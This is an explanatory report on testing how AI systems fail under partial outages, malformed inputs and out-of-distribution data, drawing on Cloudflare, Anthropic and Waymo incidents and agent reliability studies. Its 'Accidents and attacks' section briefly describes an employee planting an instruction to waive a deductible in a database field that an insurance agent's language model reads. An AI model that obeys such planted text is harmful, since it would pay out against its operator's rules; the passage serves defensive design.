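# Testing how AI systems fail: partial outages, malformed inputs and out-of-distribution data

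## Faults, errors and failures in a deployed AI system

Failure testing of AI systems means putting a system in abnormal conditions and recording what it does. In daily use, a database may stop responding, a file may arrive in the wrong format, or a customer may send a photograph of something that no training example showed. Accuracy tests mostly leave out such conditions. In those tests, the tester supplies clean, complete examples that resemble the training data and counts the right answers. Causing faults deliberately to test a system is called fault injection, which engineers began using on computer hardware in the 1970s. The findings from failure testing can go into a trustworthiness review, a documented assessment of whether a system is reliable, safe, secure and otherwise fit for a stated use. Deliberate attacks belong to the neighbouring field of security testing.

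Failures of this kind can do serious harm. *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Hong, Lian and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the 126 cases then listed in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports, and found 72 that could relate to reliability, including 29 that involved deaths or injuries. News reports favour dramatic events, so these figures cannot show how often such failures cause harm.

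### An example: the claims assistant

Suppose a motor insurer runs a claims assistant. A customer describes an accident and uploads photographs of the damage. The assistant looks up the customer's policy in a database and gets prices for the damaged parts from an outside repair-price service. It grades the damage as light, moderate or severe using an image classifier, which assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of categories. It then proposes a payment or passes the case to a human claims handler.

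This assistant is an agent, a language model that works in steps and calls tools such as databases and web services. A tool call is structured text in which the model names a tool and supplies the values the tool needs, such as a policy number. The model can reach the database only through ordinary software, which reads the call, runs the query and adds the result to the text the model processes next.

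The image classifier learned to assign grades from a collection of photographs. Any such collection has a training distribution, which describes how likely different examples are to appear in it. Here, the examples vary by car, kind of damage, camera and weather.

### From fault to failure

The vocabulary of faults, errors and failures is older than these AI systems. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) presents its definitions as a minimum consensus among several technical specialties, after work dating back to a joint committee in 1980. It defines service as a system's behaviour as its users perceive it. A failure is the event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, which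 leaves room for dispute about where the cause lies.

For example, the repair-price service used by the claims assistant might become overloaded and stop responding. If the assistant's code receives no price and writes a zero into the repair-cost field, the customer receives an offer that leaves out the repair. The missing response is the fault, the zero is the error, and delivering that offer is the failure.

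An error does not always lead to a failure. If the customer's policy lapsed last month, the assistant refuses the claim without using the price, so the zero price has no effect. A check that rejects zero prices would also prevent the failure. Avižienis and colleagues point out that many errors never reach the users, because some redundancy in the system absorbs them or because the service never needs the corrupted part of the state. This makes test results hard to interpret, because a correct answer after an injected fault may mean that the system handled the fault, or only that the faulty value made no difference in that case.

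The chain from fault to error to failure also repeats across every boundary between components. The overloaded price service's failure is an external fault for the assistant, and the assistant's wrong offer is an external fault for any payment system that acts on it. The same event can be a failure or a fault depending on where one draws the boundary of the system, so a test result is hard to interpret unless the tester states that boundary.

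Some faults lie dormant until a particular input or condition activates them. Cloudflare (2025), a company that carries and protects web traffic, described one after its outage of 18 November 2025. The company uses a machine-learning model to score each web request for signs of automation. The model depends on a file that lists its features, the traits of a request that it uses to make a prediction. The database query that generated this file was written on the assumption that the database would list each column once. That morning engineers changed the database's permissions, and the query began to return duplicates. The file normally held about 60 features, but the duplicates pushed it past 200, the limit in the software that read it. That software crashed, and people trying to reach customers' websites saw error pages. Main traffic recovered after about three hours. The faulty assumption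 had been in the query all along but caused no harm until it produced the oversized file, the error that led to the failure users saw.

Some writers use these terms differently. Nygard (2016), writing for software practitioners, uses "fault" for an incorrect internal state, which Avižienis and colleagues would call an error. In the 2004 taxonomy, "silent failure" means that a system delivers nothing at all, but in AI testing it means that a system delivers a wrong result as if it were right. The taxonomy's term for a failure without a warning is "unsignaled failure".

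### Robustness

Shahrokni and Feldt (2013), in a review of research on software robustness, quote the standard glossary of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which defines robustness as the extent to which a system or component can "function correctly" when it meets "invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions". SEBoK's *Robustness (glossary)* (2025), an entry in a systems engineering reference work, repeats the wording from a 2010 international vocabulary. The IEEE glossary (1990) has a separate entry for fault tolerance, the ability to continue normal operation despite hardware or software faults. Avižienis and colleagues define robustness as dependability with respect to external faults, which means much the same as the older definition.

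While the price service is down, the claims assistant cannot obtain a current price, so somebody has to decide beforehand what counts as correct service during an outage, perhaps a notice that the price is missing and a transfer to the claims handler. If nobody does, the assistant can satisfy its written specification and still fail its users. Avižienis and colleagues classify this omission as a fault in the specification, and they concede that people may recognise it only from its consequences.

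The definition also fits learned models poorly. It covers a database that stops responding, which is a stressful condition, and a garbled record, which is an invalid input, but not a clear photograph of an unfamiliar kind of damage. In conventional software, a specification separates valid inputs from invalid ones. Nobody can write such a rule for which photographs an image classifier can grade, so the training data serve that purpose instead. Hong and colleagues therefore treat the training dataset as defining part of the operating environment, which means that an object missing from the dataset is outside the environment the developers intended the system for.

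### The model and the system around it

A model is a mathematical function, produced by training, that turns an input into an output. The deployed system is the model together with the code, data sources, services and people it relies on in use. In *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems*, Mishra, Rao and colleagues (2024) similarly divide the system into data, model, computing infrastructure, code and people.

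To test the model alone, a tester feeds it prepared inputs and compares the outputs with known answers. If the policy database times out, meaning that it does not respond within the period the calling code allows, that code may try again, stop without running the model, or pass the model an error message, an empty record or last week's copy of the policy. The model test never executes this code, so even a perfect score cannot show what the customer will see. A tester can usefully type a timeout message into the model's input to see how the model responds, but whether such a message arrives in practice, and in what form, depends on the rest of the system.

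During the Cloudflare outage, the same oversized file reached two versions of the company's traffic-routing software. The newer version returned error pages, while the older one showed no errors but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked bots by score would have turned away large numbers of real visitors. Testing the scoring model by itself could not have predicted either result.

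Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that three infrastructure bugs degraded the answers of the company's Claude models in August and early September 2025. One bug sent requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers with the wrong configuration. It affected 0.8% of those requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change in how the company spread traffic over its machines. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third, in a compiler (the software that translates programs into machine instructions), could let a prompt succeed on one request and fail on the next. The company's evaluations missed the degradation that users were reporting, and it said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. Anthropic also blamed noisy evaluations and Claude's frequent recovery from isolated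 mistakes, so a more sensitive test might have caught some of the degradation even without running on production systems.

Claude Code, the company's programming agent, had a similar problem in the spring of 2026. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping Product Changes* (2026) reports that three changes to the product around the model caused it, and that the model's weights, the numbers set by training, were unaffected. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation of one of these changes, which was meant to clear the model's older reasoning once, when a user resumed a session after more than an hour. A bug repeated the clearing at every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive. The company has some reason to prefer explanations that don't blame its model, so outside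 confirmation would strengthen these, though they are consistent with the logic of the timeout case.

Avižienis and colleagues define trust as accepted dependence and add that the acceptance may be "unthinking". The less one system does to handle another's failures, the more it trusts that system. By this measure, a claims assistant whose code has no branch for a database timeout trusts its database completely, whether or not anyone at the insurer decided that it should.

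### Three conditions and their borders

A partial outage occurs when some of the services a system depends on become unavailable or degrade while the rest keep working. For example, the claims assistant's repair-price service can stop responding while the policy database and the image classifier run as usual.

A malformed input does not match the format that the system declares or assumes. For example, the policy database might return a record in which the deductible (the part of a loss that the customer pays) reads "see endorsement" where the code expects a number.

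An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that the process behind the training data would rarely or never produce. For example, a customer might send a sharp photograph of a burnt battery compartment to a classifier trained on photographs of dents, scratches and broken glass. Calling this photograph a fault stretches the term, since nothing is wrong with the picture. The fault could equally be the gap in the training data, which lies dormant until the photograph activates it. Treating the photograph as the fault is convenient for testing because it is the part a tester can vary.

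The definitions refer to different things (the state of a service, a rule of format, a body of training data), so a single event can satisfy more than one of them. If a database stops halfway through a reply, the service has had an outage, and the model receives a malformed input, half a record with no closing bracket. The failure of one component is a fault for the next, so a careful tester records both the cause and the form in which it arrived. An outage does not always produce a malformed input. If the database stops between two complete records, the reply may list only five of a customer's eight past claims and still pass every format check.

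A photograph from a new camera can open normally, have the right type and dimensions, and break no input rule, yet still be out-of-distribution (OOD) if the sensor renders colour and contrast in a way that the training photographs never did. This depends entirely on the training data, since a collection from hundreds of different phones may already cover the new camera's rendering. The classifier may still grade the damage in an OOD photograph correctly, but its accuracy on familiar photographs gives no assurance that it will.

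Slow responses are harder to classify. Avižienis and colleagues count late delivery as a timing failure, even if the content is correct. A price that takes forty seconds to arrive is effectively an outage for code that times out after thirty seconds, but only a delay for code that waits a minute. A tester therefore needs to know the calling code's time limit before deciding what a forty-second delay tests.

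### Accidents and attacks

An attack differs from an accidental fault in the purpose of the person behind it, though the data that reach the system may be identical. Avižienis and colleagues define an attack as a malicious external fault and attribute nonmalicious human faults to mistakes and bad decisions. Mishra and colleagues likewise separate intentional from unintentional failures, and Hong and colleagues list attacks as a cause of failure alongside poor data and departures from the training data.

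Accidental and malicious faults may also enter by the same route. An external fault can do harm only if the system already has a vulnerability, which is an internal fault that lets the external one take effect. Avižienis and colleagues compare an intrusion to physical interference that gets through for lack of shielding. Suppose the claims assistant's code passes the contents of the deductible field to the language model without checking them. Because that check is missing, the model could receive "see endorsement" after a careless database update, or an instruction to waive the deductible written in by a dishonest employee.

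During an incident, it can be hard to tell an internal fault from an attack. Engineers at Cloudflare first suspected a flood of hostile traffic. The network kept recovering and failing again because a database query ran every five minutes and produced a bad configuration file only on the parts of the database that already had new permissions. By coincidence, the company's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, also went down. Among other remedies, Cloudflare said it would check its own configuration files as strictly as it checks input from users.

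Testing for accidental faults requires different cases from testing for attacks. A tester can sample accidental faults from incident logs in roughly the proportions in which they occur, whereas an attacker searches for one input that works and then repeats it. A claims assistant that handles a thousand ordinary timeouts and garbled records may still fail on a single input crafted by an attacker, so passing tests for accidental faults is weak evidence of security.

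## What it means for an AI system to fail safely

Suppose the repair-price service behind the claims assistant stops responding while a customer waits for an offer. The resulting harm depends largely on what the assistant does next. Its possible responses fall into six classes.

| Response | What the claims assistant does |
|---|---|
| Correct result by another route | Gets current prices from a second supplier and makes the right offer |
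| Graceful degradation | Confirms the cover and the damage grade, and states that the payment will follow |
| Announced failure | Tells the customer that it cannot process the claim and passes the case to a claims handler |
| Silent failure | Makes up a plausible price and presents the offer as normal |
| Harmful action | Pays the wrong sum into the customer's account |
| Endless retrying | Keeps calling the price service and never answers |

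Graceful degradation means continuing with a reduced service that is still correct. Whether a response qualifies can depend on what the system tells the customer. An offer based on last month's prices may qualify if the insurer allows such prices during an outage and the offer states their date. If the same code produces an offer that presents outdated prices as current, that is a silent failure. A tester therefore has to record both the message the customer received and which code ran.

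The second price supplier and the claims handler are both fallbacks, meaning they take over when the normal path fails. Announcing a failure is useful only if the notice reaches someone who can act on it. If it goes to a log file that nobody reads, the customer hears nothing.

A harmful action changes something outside the system, such as a bank balance, and may be hard to reverse. It often begins as a silent failure. A claims handler can still catch a wrong offer, but an assistant with authority to pay sends the money before anyone looks. Endless retrying produces no wrong answer, so a test that counts only wrong answers will miss it. The customer waits without explanation, and the repeated calls add load to a service that may already be overloaded. Limiting the attempts turns endless retrying into an announced failure.

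### Equal success rates, unequal danger

Suppose 1,000 claims arrive during an outage, and two versions of the assistant each settle 900 of them correctly. Version A passes the other 100 to claims handlers, which costs $20 in working time per case. Version B sends out 100 wrong offers, which cost the insurer or the customer an average of $600 each.

We can compare the two versions by multiplying the share of claims that end in each kind of response by the average cost of that response, then adding up the results. If correct settlements cost nothing extra, version A costs 0.1 × $20 = $2 per claim and version B costs 0.1 × $600 = $60, although both have a success rate of 90%. If version A settled only 80% of the claims and passed on the rest, it would cost $4 per claim, still far less than version B.

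The insurer could pay people to check version B's offers. Since nothing marks the wrong ones, they would have to check all 1,000. At $20 each, that would cost $20,000, ten times as much as version A's handovers.

The result depends on the costs, which are invented for this example. The harm an announced failure does also depends on the setting. A customer can usually wait a day for a claims handler, but a car that stops in the middle of a junction immediately creates a new hazard.

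### Safe states, and whether stopping is one

A safe state is a condition that a system can reach after a fault and remain in, at acceptably low risk to people, until somebody repairs it or takes over. For the claims assistant, an unsent offer in a handler's queue is usually a safe state. Almost any driverless car can stop after a fault, but whether it can safely remain stopped depends on where it is.

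Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a case from October 2025, when Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, was testing freeway driving with part of its fleet. A routing error sent a car that was not qualified for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. The car could not continue and there was no shoulder, so it stopped in the right lane, about 30 metres past the entrance ramp. Four vehicles drove round it. After two minutes and 18 seconds, a fifth tried to do so and collided with a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two passengers complained of back pain.

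That crash was one of 78 in the article's review of Waymo's reports to the federal road-safety regulator, all involving an injury or an airbag deployment. Other drivers caused most of them. When Waymo's cars made mistakes, they were almost always too cautious. The company estimates that its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same cities, so caution may well have prevented more harm than it caused. Crash reports cannot confirm this, because they omit cases where a stopped car delays an ambulance without touching anything.

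### The San Francisco blackout of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic signals went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and then take turns. A car sometimes also sends a request to a remote assistant, an employee who can confirm it is safe to proceed, and waits for the reply. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a blog post published three days later, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a spike in requests created a backlog, and slow replies added to the congestion.

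Waymo (2026) gave fuller figures in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which issues permits for robotaxi services. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the CPUC's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. In the remaining cases, people retrieved the car.

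In its summary of a public hearing on 2 March 2026, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reported at least 63 manual retrievals and over 1,500 stalled robotaxis. The second figure must be the number of stops, since only 829 cars were in the area. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The total therefore overstates how often cars got stuck at dark signals, by an amount nobody outside the company can work out.

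The city's fire, police, emergency and transport departments described the effects in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). A disabled Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a call, delaying it by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. One public transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold. One staff member was on the line for 53 minutes.

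Waymo dates the surge in requests to about 5 p.m. and the suspension of its service to about 5:55 p.m. According to the city's records, the first firefighters to reach the burning substation, at 2:20 p.m., had to move a Waymo car that was in the way, so the evening backlog cannot explain every obstruction. The records also show that reports of trouble from the public and city staff peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension, which had stopped new trips but left cars on the streets.

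The SFMTA counted 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It acknowledges that its staff keep records to run services, not to evaluate robotaxis, and that the effects of the cars and the blackout are hard to separate. It also expects that the records miss many incidents, because staff prioritize responding to emergencies over filling out reports.

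### How a shared fault exhausts a fallback

Remote assistance was the fallback for cars that could not handle a crossing by themselves. It was also a dependency, and all the cars shared its limited capacity. A small hypothetical queue shows how such a fallback can work for any one car but fail for the whole fleet.

If 200 cars share ten operators, and each operator needs two minutes to handle a request, the operators can together answer five requests a minute. On an ordinary day, each car sends a request about once every 100 minutes, so the operators receive about two requests a minute and four of them are busy on average. If the cars need help independently of one another, the chance that more than ten need it at the same moment is well under 1%.

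During a blackout, each moving car sends a request every 20 minutes. At first the operators receive ten requests a minute and can answer five, so the backlog grows by five cars a minute. Growth then slows, because waiting cars send no new requests. The queue levels off at 100 cars, when the 100 cars still moving send five requests a minute, as many as the operators can answer. Half the fleet is then standing still, and a reply takes 20 minutes (100 waiting cars divided by five replies a minute).

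If a tester sends one car to a dark signal on an ordinary day, an operator will answer it in about two minutes. Repeating the test a thousand times, one car at a time, will give the same result, because one car never occupies more than one operator. The failure appears only if the tester darkens the signals for all 200 cars at once, which is possible in a simulation.

In this example, twenty operators would just about keep up, and so would the original ten if the cars had enough information about the blackout to go back to one request every 100 minutes. Having cars pull over to the kerb after waiting for a set time would move the queue out of the traffic but would not shorten it.

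Real streets can be worse than this model, in which every reply frees a car. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law at Stanford University, noted that some of the robotaxis were blocking others, so a reply may reach a car that cannot move. To clear such a jam, operators may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

The blackout also overloaded the company's hotline, the next fallback when remote assistance failed to move a car. According to SFCTA, Waymo said at the March hearing that the surge in requests had delayed both its replies to cars and its answers to first responders. Phone calls had also proved inadequate in an earlier emergency, on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes without an effective response. Waymo dealt with that problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

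CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reported that Waymo has about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time. Human Progress, a website that collects evidence of improving living standards, compared this number with a fleet of 3,000 vehicles and concluded that the cars handle the vast majority of situations by themselves. That conclusion is fair for an ordinary day, but a ratio of about 43 vehicles to each assistant leaves little spare capacity to handle a fault that affects hundreds of cars in one city. These figures date from February 2026 and do not show how many assistants were working on the night of the blackout.

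The claims assistant has the same weakness. A handler can take over within minutes if the price lookup fails for one claim, but if the price service is down all day, every new claim goes to the same few handlers. Each customer receives an accurate notice that a person will be in touch, but most of them wait much longer than the notice led them to expect.

### What Waymo, its critics and regulators concluded

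Waymo attributes the delays to a procedure it had outgrown. It introduced the confirmation requests out of caution during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. It has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives cars there more context and reduces requests.

Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, attributed the failure to operational management, not the cars' software (Fortune, 2025). In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), he argued that after a mishandled blackout, regulators would be "derelict" if they did not demand proof that the company could handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University and once advised the federal road-safety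 regulator, said in the same article that the government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Her proposal would add capacity for remote assistance, while Waymo's changes reduce the demand for it. An earthquake could require both, because marking a region as blacked out does not help cars that face rubble or closed roads.

Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, drew nearly the opposite lesson. He told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without a cellular connection, but that regulators had insisted on one, and that less human involvement would be safer. CBS reported that the cars had lost contact with their base when the mobile network failed, while Waymo, in its filing, blamed the volume of requests. A tester would need to cut the connection to test the first explanation, and keep it open while flooding the operators with requests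 to test the second.

Regulators at the CPUC began by sending companies written questions in January 2026. Waymo at first claimed confidentiality for its data on stops, then chose to release the blackout totals. It told the commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issue that needed new rules. Waymo later answered a staff request for its procedures on rider safety during operational disruptions (CPUC, 2026).

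On 4 July 2026, around a dozen Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco, and some ran out of battery, according to SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*. Within two weeks, Mayor Daniel Lurie asked California for statewide standards on how driverless cars should operate during major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). U.S. Representative Kevin Mullin has proposed a federal bill on hotlines and training for first responders (KQED, *'Waymo' Coordination Needed*).

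### Stopping too readily and continuing too readily

A car that never stopped for confirmation would have kept traffic moving during the blackout, but it would also have entered some junctions when it should not have. Waymo's cars have also entered other places they should not have. In May 2026 the company took its cars off freeways nationwide after they had repeatedly driven into closed construction zones, according to *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure* (Hatlestad, 2026), an article by a public transport campaigner. Three cars later drove into another closure on US 101. In November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) ordered the company off the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard", according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). These incidents involved construction closures, not dark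 signals, so they are not evidence that the changes made after the blackout went too far.

In principle, a car should stop when the expected harm of continuing (probability multiplied by severity) is greater than the expected harm of stopping. During a blackout the harm of stopping rises, because replies take longer and each stationary car holds up others. A rule that suits a two-minute wait may be wrong for a twenty-minute one, even if the car's view of the junction is the same. A car cannot detect this change from its own cameras, so it needs information about the whole fleet, which Waymo's new regional marking partly supplies. Pulling over reduces the harm of stopping, if there is space at the kerb.

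The company's engineers know most about what their cars can do, which is a good reason to let them set the detailed thresholds. But the company does not bear all the harm when its cars fail. It answers for collisions through claims and recalls, and it can lose its permit, but it may never have to compensate the patient who waits 40 minutes for an ambulance. This is a reason for a public authority to set limits on the outcome, such as how long a stopped car may block a street that emergency vehicles need, and for the company to decide how to meet them.

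The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency wants regulators to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size. Companies would have to test these plans with public agencies in discussion exercises and, where requested, on the road. The agency also wants data on the number, duration and location of vehicle stops.

Waymo replied that it has already made the necessary improvements. That may be right, but outsiders cannot check it without knowing how many requests arrive per minute in an emergency, how many operators are on duty and how long each request takes. Of these, only the approximate worldwide number of operators is public. At the March hearing, the company declined to disclose its ratio of operators to cars, how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic, or when it would have more capacity to respond.

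## Partial outages and how testers simulate them

During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's remote assistance kept running but answered slowly. Other dependencies fail by returning an error, refusing a connection or sending only part of a reply. The claims assistant relies on separate services for policies, prices and payments, and its calls to them can fail in at least seven ways.

| Fault | What the calling code receives | When a retry helps |
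|---|---|---|
| Timeout | Nothing within the time limit | If the delay was brief and repeating the request is safe |
| Server error | An error code from the service | If the service recovers, but not if the request itself causes the error |
| Rate limit | A refusal because of too many requests | After a wait (an immediate retry adds to the excess) |
| Refused connection | A notice that nothing is accepting connections | Once the service has restarted |
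| Denied access | A refusal of the caller's credentials | Only after someone renews the credentials or permissions |
| Truncated reply | The first part of the answer | If the connection broke, but not if the service cuts every long reply |
| Empty reply | An answer with no content | If the emptiness is a fault |

An error code or a refusal shows that something went wrong, but an empty reply may not. The database returns an empty list of past claims for a customer who has never made one, and it may return the same empty list if it cannot reach the records.

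### Transient and persistent faults

A transient fault, such as a dropped network packet, clears by itself within the time the caller can wait, while a persistent fault, such as an expired password, lasts until somebody repairs it. Some faults come and go, as Cloudflare's outage did in its early stages, when good and bad configuration files alternated. The calling code can't determine from a single timeout which kind of fault caused it.

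The value of a retry depends almost entirely on whether failures are independent. Suppose each call to the repair-price service has an independent 20% chance of failing. The chance that a call and three retries all fail is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.16%. But if the service is down for an hour, four calls within a minute during that hour will all fail. A tester who injects only independent faults will therefore overestimate how well retries work during an outage.

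To avoid overloading a failing service, engineers usually limit the number of attempts and make the code wait longer after each one (backoff). But attempts can multiply across layers of software. If three layers each make up to four attempts, one customer request can turn into 64 calls to the failing service. An agent adds another layer, because the language model can read an error message and call the tool again.

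### Actions that may already have happened

Repeating a request after a timeout is harmless if the request only looks up a price, but it can cause a claim to be paid twice. Suppose the assistant orders a payment of $1,800. The payment service transfers the money, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. After thirty seconds the assistant's code reports a timeout, just as it would if the order had never reached the service. If the code retries, the service pays again and the customer receives $3,600 in total.

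Suppose 100 payment requests time out, 60 after the transfer and 40 before it. Retrying them all would pay 60 customers twice, and giving up on them all would leave 40 unpaid. No rule based on the timeout alone can avoid both errors.

Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, describe four faults of this kind. An atomic action either happens completely or not at all, and its reply correctly reports which. These faults break that assumption:

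- **Timeout after dispatch:** the service carries out the request, or starts to, but the caller's time limit expires before the reply arrives.
- **Partial success:** the service carries out only some of the steps, for example transferring the money without marking the claim as paid.
- **Delayed visibility:** the payment has gone through, but the copy of the database that the assistant reads does not show it yet.
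- **Conflicting update:** a claims handler changes the claim after the assistant has read it, so the assistant's own update fails.

One protection is an idempotency key. An operation is idempotent if running it several times has the same effect as running it once. Setting a claim's status to "paid" is idempotent, but transferring $1,800 is not. To make the transfer safe to repeat, the assistant's code creates a unique identifier for the payment and sends it with every attempt. The payment service stores the identifiers it has already processed. If it receives the same identifier again, it returns the original confirmation and moves no money.

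This works only if the service supports such keys and the key stays the same across attempts. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues compute the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and a time interval. If a language model rewords the payment note before retrying, this formula could produce a new key, which could lead to a second payment. It is safer for ordinary code to create the key once, before the first attempt, and reuse it.

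Before it retries, the code can also check whether a payment on this claim already exists. The check has to cover the amount and the recipient, because a partial success may leave an incomplete record. It must also be able to return "unknown" as well as "done" and "not done", since a recent payment may not be visible yet. If the result is "unknown", the code should wait and check again.

### An experiment with verified tool calls

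Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues combined these protections in a wrapper, a layer of code between the agent and its tools. After an unclear reply, the wrapper waits, checks the state and retries once, but only if the check finds that the action did not happen.

They tested it in a simulated environment with an agent built on Google's Gemini Flash-Lite. In one task, the agent had to create a customer record, activate it and send exactly one welcome message. In the other, it had to enter an invoice and mark the record as complete. The researchers injected all four faults at three levels. For instance, the probability of a timeout after dispatch was 5%, 20% or 35%. For comparison, they instructed a second version of the agent to retry without checking and to leave out idempotency keys. Each version ran 25 times on each task at each fault level, for 300 runs in total.

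| Task | Fault level | Success: blind retry | Success: verified | Duplicates: blind retry | Duplicates: verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activate customer | Low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Activate customer | Medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% |
| Activate customer | High | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| Record invoice | Low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| Record invoice | Medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% |
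| Record invoice | High | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

On the invoice task at the high fault level, blind retrying succeeded in 96% of runs and left duplicates in 76%, so at least 72% of runs did both. A tester who checked only whether the invoice was in the database would have scored those runs as correct.

With 25 runs per cell, a single run changes a figure by four percentage points. The fall in duplicates is significant at the 5% threshold in four of the six comparisons. The p-values for the other two, the customer task at the low and medium levels, are just above the threshold (0.0502 and 0.062), although the researchers at one point describe the fall as significant throughout. The gain in success is significant only for the customer task at the high level.

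The wrapper left duplicates in up to 20% of runs. If every tool had honoured the keys, they should have prevented repeats of the same action, so either some tools ignored them or the agent issued fresh calls with new keys. The comparison also favours the wrapper because the other agent was instructed to be careless. An ordinary agent might sometimes check before retrying, so the wrapper might improve on it by less.

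A separate run on the customer task compared the parts of the wrapper. Blind retrying succeeded about 58% of the time and caused duplicates in about 42% of runs. Checking and then retrying if necessary succeeded 72% of the time and caused duplicates in 28% of runs. Checking and never retrying succeeded 80% of the time and caused duplicates in 20% of runs. The last two results are too close to prove that retrying after a check did harm, but there is no sign that it helped. Most of the benefit seems to have come from the check.

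### How a fault injector works

Testers could wait for such faults to happen, or unplug a server, but most use a fault injector, a piece of code that imitates the fault. A typical injector for the claims assistant works in four steps:

1. **It wraps the tool call.** The tester replaces the function that fetches a price with another of the same name, which takes the same inputs. The agent's own code does not change.
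2. **It draws a fault.** At each call, the injector generates a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below the chosen fault rate, say 0.2, the injector picks a fault from a list in which each type has a set share.
3. **It applies a persistence rule.** The fault may last for one call, for ten minutes or for the rest of the task. If it lasts for one call, a retry will probably succeed. If it lasts for the rest of the task, the agent needs another source or has to announce a failure.
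4. **It logs the result.** The log should contain the type of fault, the call it affected, what the agent received, whether the real tool ran, and the final answer and state.

A fault injector that returns a timeout without running the payment tool simulates a request that never reached the tool. To simulate a lost confirmation, the injector has to run the tool on a test database and then discard the reply. The agent receives the same timeout message in both cases, but a retry causes a duplicate payment only in the second.

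The injector's position also affects what the test measures. Most software already retries failed calls, so if the tester places the injector between the tool and the retry code, many faults never reach the model. That is a fair test of the deployed system. To find out how the model responds to faults, the tester has to place the injector between the retry code and the model, or count the faults that get through.

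A fixed seed, the starting value of the random number generator, makes the draws repeatable. Two agents can still encounter different faults if they make their calls in a different order, so a careful tester ties each draw to a particular task and step. Testing at several fault rates can show where performance begins to drop. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), a benchmark whose faults include transient timeouts, uses several fault levels. Its method comes from chaos engineering, in which software engineers inject faults on purpose, sometimes in systems serving real customers.

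### The Princeton reliability study

The broadest of these experiments, Princeton University's *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), tested agents built on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. It measured twelve aspects of reliability, including fault robustness, whether an agent gives the same result on repeated runs, and whether its stated confidence matches its accuracy.

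The researchers used two sets of tasks. The first was the 165-question validation set of the GAIA benchmark. These questions require steps such as searching the web, reading files and running code, and each has one correct answer. The second was 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, in which the agent serves a simulated customer and the tester compares the final state of the booking database with the correct one. They left out the other 24 tasks because earlier work had found errors in them.

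Each agent first did the tasks under normal conditions, then with a 20% chance of a fault on each call. Its fault score is its accuracy under faults divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 75% to 72% scores 0.96. Dividing by normal accuracy separates robustness from ability, so a weak agent can score as well as a strong one.

Most of the scores were close to 1. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website with the group's results, 12 of the 15 agents averaged 0.95 or higher over both sets of tasks, and the lowest average was 0.81. On GAIA alone, 14 agents scored at least 0.95 and one scored 0.62, according to Princeton's *Benchmark* page. The low score appears to belong to GPT-5.2, judging by how the figures for the two sets of tasks average out. The same model scored 1.00 on τ-bench, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.2* page.

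Rabanser and colleagues concluded that most models recover reliably from tool errors, timeouts and malformed replies. They contrasted this with the models' sensitivity to rewording. Some agents lost much more accuracy when the researchers rephrased the instructions than when they injected faults, and the researchers found this counterintuitive. They also warned that their faults cover only a small part of what agents meet in use. (Their separate test of changed data formats gave high scores too.)

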